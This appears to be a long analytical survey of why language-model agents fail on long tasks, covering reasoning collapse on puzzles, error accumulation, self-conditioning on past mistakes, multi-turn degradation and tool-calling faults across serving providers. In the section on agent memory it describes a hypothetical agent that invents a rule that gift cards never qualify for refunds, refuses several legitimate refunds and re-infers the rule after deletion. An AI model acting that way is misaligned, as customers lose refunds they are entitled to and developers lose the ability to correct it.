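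However, the Apple data don't fit a constant error rate per move. If "almost every time" at five disks means 95 per cent, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about 99.8 per cent of moves right and should have solved about two-thirds of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. Each move was apparently more likely to be wrong in the larger puzzle. Oddly, the model also sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

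Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 without it, so that the model always chose the most probable token. It still collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also accumulate errors that aren't random.

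Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. Raju and Netrapalli propose that attention is always slightly off, and that these small errors build up over a long stretch of similar tokens. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold and a wrong token wins. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to

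accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.00001, accuracy is above 99.9 per cent at length 100, 92 per cent at 200, 46 per cent at 400 and 10 per cent at 1,000. Under the pⁿ formula, a model that scored 46 per cent at 400 would already have dropped to 82 per cent at 100. A plateau followed by a steep fall can therefore come from small errors alone, as long as they are correlated.

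Raju and Netrapalli tested this on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. The formula fitted most of the results well, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. Assuming independent errors gave a poor fit. The formula is a serious alternative to the collapse view for Hanoi, which belongs to the same class of tasks. But it predicts only whether a whole answer is right, so it doesn't explain why the first mistake comes so early in larger puzzles. It also seems a poor fit for River Crossing, where the answer is short and the difficulty lies in the rules.

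Researchers also use "reasoning collapse" for something that happens within a single answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5 classified between 54 and 62 per cent of wrong maths answers from Qwen models as collapsed. The share changed little with model size, but larger models gave fewer wrong answers and therefore fewer collapsed ones. The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights gave 1,452 collapsed answers out of 4,800, compared with 717 for the 32-billion-weight model. Because these were ordinary maths problems marked by another model, the results can't locate a limit on complexity, but they suggest that whatever GPT-5 was detecting becomes rarer in larger models.

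### Newer models, with and without code

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the Apple tests to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. It tested newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro alongside the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy was high on easy versions but dropped abruptly as the puzzles got harder, often by more than 50 per cent. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and gains on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

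These drops may not be collapses of reasoning. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse point as the complexity at which accuracy falls fastest, but any declining curve has such a point, including one produced by a constant chance of error at each step. They expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually, although they also note that compounding errors make accuracy on Tower of Hanoi fall sharply. The code printed in their paper to verify Checker Jumping solutions also accepts jumps over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid, so those scores may be too high.

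*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes a better-controlled test. The test uses a hidden, randomly generated rule that turns a row of bits into a single output bit. Each term in the rule checks whether four particular bits are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms pass. The model sees the first g terms and 32 example rows, and has to work out the next term. To do this, it must subtract the effect of every known term, so g measures the depth of the problem. Because the rules are random, the model can't have memorised them. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

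They tested two 2026 models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at high reasoning effort:

| Depth g | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 0/100 | 44/46 | 49/50 |

Four more of Sol's runs with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Counting them as failures would lower its score to 88 per cent.

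So newer models that work without tools still decline steeply. Slips in individual checks may still be the cause. About half the known terms matter in any one row, so the 32 rows need roughly 240 checks at depth 15 and 2,000 at depth 127. If every check has to be right and Opus gets through 240 of them 60 per cent of the time, it should get through 2,000 about 1 per cent of the time. It scored 3 per cent. Sol's score fell more steeply than this predicts, unless its ten out of ten was partly luck.

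Running code appears to make the difference, rather than knowing the method or having another chance to think. Koplow and colleagues let smaller Qwen models solve one step with code, left the working program in their context and then disabled execution. On the next step, the models did no better than chance, even with three chances to revise. This resembles the Hanoi result, in which having the algorithm in the prompt did not help a model that had to carry it out in text.

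This result is good evidence that some of the collapse comes from a lack of tools. However, the task suits code unusually well because it has exact rules and one correct answer. A code interpreter helps an agent less when the hard part is deciding what a customer means or which policy applies.

### Does computing theory set a limit?

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Vishal Sikka of Vianai Systems and Varin Sikka argue mathematically that some tasks are beyond language models. They start from the fact that a model does a fixed amount of computing for an input of a given length. They found that one small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the question is easy or hard. For a prompt of N tokens, the work grows as N²·d, where d is the number of values that represent each token.

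They reason that a task that needs more steps than this can't be completed in fewer. They conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task whose complexity is n³ or higher, with n smaller than N. They also argue that one agent can't in general check another's work on such tasks. For example, proving by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes.

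The theorem doesn't hold as stated. A complexity of n³ describes only how the work grows with n. Multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices by the standard method takes 27 multiplications, far fewer than 109 billion operations. The argument also fails for larger matrices, because they make the prompt longer. Two n × n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt length N grows at least as fast as n². The model's computation, which grows with N², therefore grows at least as fast as n⁴, faster than the n³ that the task requires.

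More importantly, the bound applies to a single pass through the model, and the model makes a new pass for every token it writes. If it writes T tokens before it answers, the total computation grows roughly as (N + T)²·d, and the length of the prompt doesn't limit T. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can compute more when they write intermediate text. With perfect precision and unlimited text, a transformer can exactly solve the repetitive tasks they study.

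Sikka and Sikka doubt that thinking helps, for two reasons. First, they argue that a single step of the reasoning may itself be too complex, but this isn't a problem for tasks that divide into easy steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Second, they argue that real token budgets are far too small for many tasks. This is a sound practical point, and a model must also write all the tokens correctly. But this limit depends on cost and accuracy, which can change.

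Tools weaken the bound further, because an agent can write a short program and have the computer do the long calculation. The proof counts only the model's own operations, so it doesn't cover such an agent, even though the theorem explicitly mentions agents. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together can do more than a single model. A system made of many model calls has since completed a Tower of Hanoi run of more than a million moves without an error.

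Agents still can't solve some problems, such as proving by brute force which route through thousands of cities is best, but ordinary computers can't solve these either. The twelve-step refund needs only a few lookups and one subtraction, so if an agent gets it wrong, the reason isn't a shortage of computing power.

### Are the failures consistent?

If a model lacks a sound method for a task, it might make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which happens. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

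error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the others has an incoherence of 0. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task has an incoherence of 0.5, because its bias² and its variance are both 0.25.

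The study tested the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, attempts with more reasoning or more actions gave less consistent results. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could be the real cause. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was clearly higher in the longer one.

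This still doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because a run that starts badly may both go on longer and end in a more random answer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet 4, which suggests that length itself isn't the main cause. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

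The results count against the idea that models fail at complex tasks mainly because they apply the same wrong method each time. They don't rule out a collapse in reasoning, since a model with no method might guess, and its guesses would also vary.

Whether failures come from variance or bias also affects what a developer can do about them. Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, so it can remove inconsistent errors, but it doesn't reduce bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on science questions. They caution that averaging is impractical for agents that act in the world, because they usually can't return to the starting state and try again.

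## The view that a long run degrades the model

On this view, the text that builds up in an agent's context window during a long run makes later steps harder to get right. The agent's weights don't change while it works, so if it does worse at step 90 than at an equally hard step 1, the accumulated text is probably the cause. If so, clearing the history halfway through a task may help a lot, whereas it would make no difference if errors were simply compounding at a constant rate.

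The text can do harm in three ways. First, it can grow so long that the model uses it less well, which developers call context rot. During the refund, an agent might overlook a gift card in a profile it read much earlier. Second, the text can contain an early guess that the model keeps relying on after better information arrives. The agent might assume at the start that the money goes back to the credit card and never revise that. Third, the model can copy its own mistakes from the text. The agent might send one badly formed database call after another because its history is full of them. Thinking models from late 2025 still lose accuracy on long inputs, and models from GPT-5 onward still rely too much on early guesses. The best of them copy their own mistakes much less, but still do so to some extent.

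### A running sum with planted errors

The clearest evidence of copying comes from Sinha and colleagues, who designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "grape" is 41, "chair" is −17 and "stone" is 8, the correct replies are 41, 24 and 32.

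Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights attempted this without thinking. All but the two smallest got the first word right nearly every time. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50 per cent chance of an error-free run within 15 turns, far sooner than it would have with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent. Accuracy per turn also fell, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each turn only on whether the model correctly updated its previous total. An earlier error in that total didn't automatically lower later scores.

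To find out why, they replaced the models' past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every past answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the history. The smaller models did decline in this case, but three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose, including in these three models.

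Increasing model size therefore solved the length problem, at least over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues think self-conditioning may result from training, much of which rewards the most likely continuation of a text. After a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps when the context contains good examples but hurts when it contains mistakes.

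With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Asking models without thinking to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Thinking may help because reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. It may also help because the history omits the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The models' thinking did not refer back to their earlier answers.

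Simpler remedies helped less. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the old total before adding to it, Gemma models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner and then did worse. Qwen3's thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped Gemma3-12B, which is evidence against voting as an easy way to raise accuracy per step. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a great deal, but in this task the latest total contains everything the next turn needs from the history, which is true of few real tasks. In Mittal's tests, shortening the history made the decline steeper.

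Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without any intermediate reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude about one in 1,900. This measurement doesn't test self-conditioning in GPT-5, because a single turn has no earlier answers to copy.

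The task is also very artificial. A real agent chooses among many actions, may have more than one right plan, and can sometimes repair a mistake. To see whether the effect occurs in practice, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because it never knew the right action, so these shares probably overstate how common self-conditioning is.

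Longer and more realistic tests have the same problem. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025 to test long-term coherence, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. As the run continues, the history gets longer and contains more mistakes, so a poor result can't show whether the length or the mistakes caused it.

### Wrong reasoning is harder to ignore than wrong answers

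A planted total is only a number. An agent's history can also contain a whole line of bad reasoning, and thinking protects less well against that. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 thinking models problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, together with one or two failed solutions. The prompt told the model to check each draft before writing its own answer. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, the scores were:

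| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

GPT-5 lost between zero and six points across four maths contests. Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four, but its three published scores on this contest are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

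Qwen3-32B loses more than 20 points here, although wrong totals did not hurt the Qwen3 thinking models in the running sum. This is probably because a wrong total contains no argument, so the model can set it aside and do the next small sum, while a failed proof addresses the same problem the model has to solve and includes a plausible way to start. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution is a tree of operations, so they counted how many edits turn one solution into another. The solutions that models wrote after seeing a failed draft were closer to that draft than the solutions they wrote without it.

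On most tasks, telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the loss in accuracy. When they spotted the error themselves, two Nvidia Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B scored far below normal even then. GPT-OSS-20B also got steadily worse when it had to revise its own answer over several rounds, but improved with voting over independent attempts. An agent that has failed at something twice may do better retrying from a clean prompt than retrying with the failures in its context.

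A history of mistakes isn't always harmful, though. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and self-recovery in agents, tested whether recovering from one error in a run helps with the next. Agents recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors when the earlier one was of the same type, compared with 47.5 per cent when it was of a different type. Some types may be easier to fix, which would produce the same pattern. Still, the result fits the idea that models continue whatever their history contains, since a model can copy a repair that appears there.

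### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Early guesses lead to worse answers even in short conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One instruction is to write a database query that finds large stores. In the split version, the simulated user first asks for large stores, then suggests measuring size by the number of products, and only later explains that "large" means more products than the average store has. A model that writes its query after the first message has to guess what "large" means.

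Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, on tasks that included code, database queries, tool calls and school maths. On average, the models performed 39 per cent worse when they received the instruction in pieces rather than whole. The rewording didn't cause the drop, because models given all the pieces in one message kept 95 per cent of their normal performance. Length didn't cause it either, since every conversation stayed under 20,000 tokens and most fitted in 8,000. The scoring even favoured the split version, because a model could answer after every message and they counted its best attempt.

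The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from consistency. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction across turns lowered aptitude by 16 per cent but more than doubled unreliability. On the same instruction, a model scored about 50 points higher in a good run than in a bad one. Setting the model to choose its most likely token at each step didn't help much, because the simulated user's wording still varied and small early differences led to different guesses.

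Laban and colleagues found that models offered complete answers too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers when the missing facts arrived. Thinking didn't prevent this, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 86 to 53 per cent on code and from 92 to 35 per cent on database queries. Thinking models' replies were also about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

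Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message recovered part of the loss. A warning in the system prompt that the conversation might be incomplete gained only about one per cent. Gathering the requirements into a single message and starting a new conversation works best. This is easy for a person in a chat but harder for an agent that has already changed a customer's order.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a later test by Laban's team in which the average drop was 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder compares split instructions with the same pieces in one message, and the original drop measured that way was closer to 36 per cent than 39.

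Training can reduce the effect. Li (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, reports that reinforcement learning which also rewarded a model for holding back when it lacked information raised performance from 62.6 to 75.1 per cent. This suggests that post-training can reduce premature answers. Such training would be useful for a shop's agent, because customers rarely state everything at once.

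### Longer inputs still cost accuracy

Large models handled a hundred turns of the running sum easily, but that history was short and tidy. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents in an environment whose description can be made longer. Most models scored above 70 per cent with an 8,000-token description, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96 per cent. Accuracy dropped quickly across models as the description grew. Their scores began to diverge at around 32,000 tokens, and at greater lengths the leading proprietary models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones. GPT-5.2 started lower than Claude but was steadier.

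Some of this decline may come from lost text rather than from poor use of the text the model had. When the description exceeded a model's limit, the harness cut the earlier part, and the agent had to call its tools again to recover it. Even so, a drop that begins well inside the context window shows that the window's advertised size is a poor guide to how much text a model can use well.

The best models can perform well over long runs. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), which gives models long records of an agent's interaction with an environment, Grok 4.1 stayed above a score of 50 up to two million tokens. Open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Qwen3 series started with lower scores, which fell to almost zero by one million tokens. Scores fell most on tasks that required exact positions in the record.

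Long contexts seem to degrade models more when they act as web agents than when they read long documents. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which agents succeeded on 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks but on fewer than 10 per cent when the same tasks were placed within a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context window, but the agents had mostly lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops, which better retrieval alone wouldn't have fixed.

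Length also makes errors harder to find. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models grade the steps of recorded agent runs. Their accuracy at locating the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of the runs. Some decline is expected, because a longer run has more steps to check. But a Gemini model stayed fairly steady with thinking on and got much worse with thinking off, so thinking appears to help. An agent that can't find the first mistake in its own history is unlikely to repair it.

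### Ten open models on longer work

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. They wrote 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to two hours or more. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, and 23,392 runs finished. In the plain harness, average success fell from 76 per cent on the shortest tasks to 52 per cent on the longest.

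The kind of work mattered a great deal. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Domain | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Much of this is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its length for an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. If an agent only reads five files and writes one, the run is too short for much degradation.

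Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, because agents persist in their mistakes. Their example is Qwen3-30B, which succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks. If a long task is equivalent to four short ones, the model should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22 per cent. However, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this formula predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded on 92.9 per cent of short tasks and 84.8 per cent of long ones, where the formula predicts 74.5 per cent. These figures are therefore weak evidence that agents get worse as they work.

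They also point to GLM-4.5 Air, which failed to complete even the first subtask in 1 per cent of the shortest tasks and 25 per cent of the longest. They read this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but it could equally mean that the long tasks were harder from the beginning.

### What counts as a meltdown

Agents sometimes stop making progress altogether and begin to repeat calls, contradict what they saw earlier or invent results. Khanal and colleagues call this a meltdown, and they tried to detect it from the mix of tools an agent uses. They take the last five tool calls, work out the share pᵢ that went to each tool, and calculate the entropy, a measure of how varied the calls are:

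H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The detector reports a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier. With only five calls, few values are possible:

| Last five tool calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, three and two times | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, at most two times each | 1.52 | No |
| Four different tools | 1.92 | Yes |
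| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The detector can therefore trigger only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that repeatedly makes the same call, the clearest kind of meltdown, scores zero. One that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web, writes a file and runs a test gets the highest possible score, although that may be the right way to work.

On the longest tasks, the detector flagged 19 per cent of runs by DeepSeek V3, 13 per cent by MiniMax M2.5 and 4 per cent by Kimi K2.5, the three strongest models in the study. It flagged no runs by the other seven. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models attempt ambitious plans that sometimes get out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models use more kinds of tools. The rates would be more convincing if flagged runs failed much more often than other runs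 by the same model.

Repetition is also an unreliable sign of degradation. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. More than 90 per cent of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, often because the agent had to check the same measurement again to see whether a system was recovering.

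### One fault or many

The same labelled runs show how differently models can fail. Sebin and colleagues counted how many of 14 kinds of failure appeared in each unsuccessful run:

| Model | Share of root causes found, on average | Kinds of failure per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Gemini's failures were usually isolated. It often found the right signals but stopped before checking them, and the rest of the run was sound. GPT-OSS-120B's failures tended to cascade from a small early reasoning error to a departure from the task and then to total confusion. It lost track of earlier history in 24 per cent of its runs, while Gemini never did. When a tool returned a minor error, Kimi K2 sometimes abandoned the fault it was meant to diagnose and started debugging its own scripts.

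The counts alone don't show that one failure caused the next. A weak model would make more kinds of mistakes even if each had a separate cause. Sebin and colleagues describe sequences that look causal, but confirming this would take an experiment like the one with planted sums, in which someone corrects the early error and lets the run continue. The distinction matters for repairs. An agent with Gemini's profile may need only a check before it finishes, while a GPT-OSS-120B run would probably still fail if only one of its five problems were corrected.

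### Memory can preserve the mistakes

Letting agents keep notes didn't improve any of the ten models Khanal and colleagues tested on tasks longer than half an hour, though it seems a natural remedy if a cluttered history degrades the model. In their other harness, the agent could save notes with a tool call, and the harness inserted all of them into the system prompt at every turn. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B's from 0.71 to 0.58. Two more models lost 0.06 or more, and the other six changed by 0.03 or less.

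Each run had a limited number of steps and tokens, and writing and rereading notes uses both, so a larger budget might have weakened the result. But *AgentLongBench* found a similar result. Its memory systems mostly did worse than the plain model with the full record in context, because its puzzles depend on every earlier clue and a summary or a search drops some of them.

An agent's notes can also lead it to repeat an error after the original has been removed. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines agents that turn their experience into general rules and reuse them on later tasks. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that gift cards never qualify for refunds, and refuses several refunds as a result. Even if a developer deletes the rule, the agent may infer it again from the records of those refusals. The study found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this pattern, although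 they don't prove that the earlier rules produced the later ones. It proposes keeping the raw records and writing temporary guidance for each new task, so that no rule carries over to the next one.

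## The view that tool calling is the weak point

On this view, many agents fail where the model's text becomes an action, or where the result of the action becomes text again. This can happen even when the agent has a short, tidy history and a sound plan. A person can read a chat reply with a missing bracket, but a tool call with the same mistake may never run. A model may correctly work out that the customer should get $100 on her gift card, and the refund can still fail because of a wrong field, a strict parser or a misleading reply from the database.

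The argument is most convincing for long and unusual tasks. The twelve-step refund needs about eight tool calls, and each can fail. The shop's own tools probably never appeared in the model's training, so the model can rely only on their descriptions. A benchmark that uses other tools, or runs the model on another company's servers, could miss the faults that stop this agent.

### One call in the refund

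At step 11 the agent returns the three items. The harness has already placed a schema in the prompt, which is a structured description of a tool and the arguments it takes:

```
name: return_items
description: Return items from a delivered order. One return per order.
arguments:
  order_id (text)
  item_ids (list of text)
  refund_to (text): ID of the original payment method or a gift card
```

The model should then write a call such as:

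```
{"name": "return_items",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "W4417",
               "item_ids": ["101", "102", "103"],
               "refund_to": "giftcard_88"}}
```

The call can go wrong at seven points:

| Point in the call | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The harness puts the schema in the prompt | It leaves out the rule about one return per order, so the model returns a single item first |
| The model chooses a tool | It picks a cancellation tool, which only works before delivery |
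| The model writes the arguments | It copies the number of another order |
| The software parses the text | It doesn't recognise the call and shows it to the customer as a message |
| The function runs | The database records the return, but the reply times out |
| The model reads the result | It takes "return requested" to mean that the money has arrived |
| The agent checks the final state | It skips the check and never notices that only two items went through |

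The cancellation tool would probably return an error, and the agent could then try something else. But if the agent entered the number of another delivered order, there might be no error. Software can check that a call matches its schema, but this schema only requires the order number to be text.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, recorded similar mistakes in Corecraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts. One task was to find customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tiers who had high-priority support tickets. Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for tickets from a customer whose ID was "gold". GPT-4o found the right customers but then put "high" in the ticket's status field instead of its priority field. In another task, Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium had to list the buyers of a recalled product. They skipped the product search and entered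 the product's name where the order search required its ID.

### The same weights at different providers

A company can run an open model on its own servers or rent it from one of several providers. The weights are the same everywhere, but the software that connects them to tools may differ.

A language model reads one sequence of tokens. A chat template is a small program that turns the system prompt, the tool schemas and the messages into that sequence, with special markers between them. A parser then extracts the tool calls from the model's output. Some providers also use constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break a required format. For example, if the prompt lists three tools, this can prevent the model from calling a fourth.

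vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how badly this can go wrong. vLLM is an open-source program for running models, and the test sent about 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, a 2025 open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. On vLLM, the model produced 218.

Most of the failures came from the chat template. It needed a setting that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn, but vLLM passed on only the settings a template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template didn't declare this one. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also converted empty messages into a data structure, which the template printed into the prompt as stray code.

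The parser also discarded some calls because their labels were in the wrong format. It required labels such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". The model had often copied the short form from earlier calls in the conversation, much as models copy wrong sums from their history. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by relabelling old calls before the model reads them.

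After the repairs, the results table shows 1,007 valid calls, though the accompanying text gives 971. Another 318 calls failed the schema check. In some of these, the model called a tool that wasn't included in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation history. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with constrained decoding, a safeguard that vLLM lacked at the time.

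The test came from Moonshot. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and that customers had no easy way to check. The verifier sends a provider requests that Moonshot's own service has already answered. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents one version of the test, describes a score for how closely the provider's decisions to call a tool agree with Moonshot's, with 0.73 out of 1 as a rough pass mark. The test separately checks each call against the tool's schema. The repaired vLLM setup scored 0.84 for agreement, although 24 per cent of its calls failed the schema check. A call that refunds the wrong order could pass both checks.

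When it released Kimi K2.6, Moonshot reported in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that differences between its own service and other providers' services were "widespread". Many earlier complaints came from wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its tokens. Moonshot sells access to its service, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the specific faults in the vLLM test support it.

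Newer models have these problems as well. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) gives results from June 2026 for seven open models on Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models. It compares release 1.2 with a newer development version and sorts the failures by likely cause:

| Model | Release 1.2: Dynamo faults | Release 1.2: other faults | Newer version: Dynamo faults | Newer version: other faults |
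|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 received 36 requests in each version and the other models between 46 and 48. In release 1.2, Dynamo accounted for 32 of the 51 failed requests, but a single bug can cause several failures.

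Kimi K2.6 improved from 22 failures to two, almost entirely through repairs to Dynamo. In some of the failures, the model had written a tool call, but it ended up in the model's thinking and Dynamo didn't pass it on as a call. GPT-OSS-120B still failed 14 times. It made one call when the request required several, and it answered a simple calculation in text instead of using the tool. Better parsing can therefore fix most of one model's failures and almost none of another's. NVIDIA was evaluating its own software, but the results are unfavorable to it because they trace most of Kimi's failures to Dynamo.

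In the newer version, a database query in Gemma's tool call still broke off early if it contained text that looked like a marker. This fault is easy to overlook because the tool call seems complete. The shortened query might return an error, or it might run and return the wrong records.

### Why a wrong value does more damage than an error

Suppose the payment lookup at step 6 of the refund times out. The agent receives an error message and can try again. If the lookup instead returns $120 when the customer paid $100, the agent has no obvious reason to repeat it.

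The difference adds up over a task. If each of twelve steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault, an agent that sees each error and retries the step once will complete all twelve about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the faults instead produce wrong values that the agent never notices, it will succeed only about 89 per cent of the time.

In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle both kinds of fault, using 327 tasks in a simulated shop with 1,665 tools. The schemas for that many tools would fill a large part of most context windows. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) used 29 simple tools whose descriptions took just over 2,000 tokens, and at that rate 1,665 would take about 115,000. The agents in PlanBench-XL therefore had to search for tools, by the information they already had or by the information they needed. Each search returned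 at most 30 tools. The shortest solution to each task took five to nine calls, and agents had up to 100 turns.

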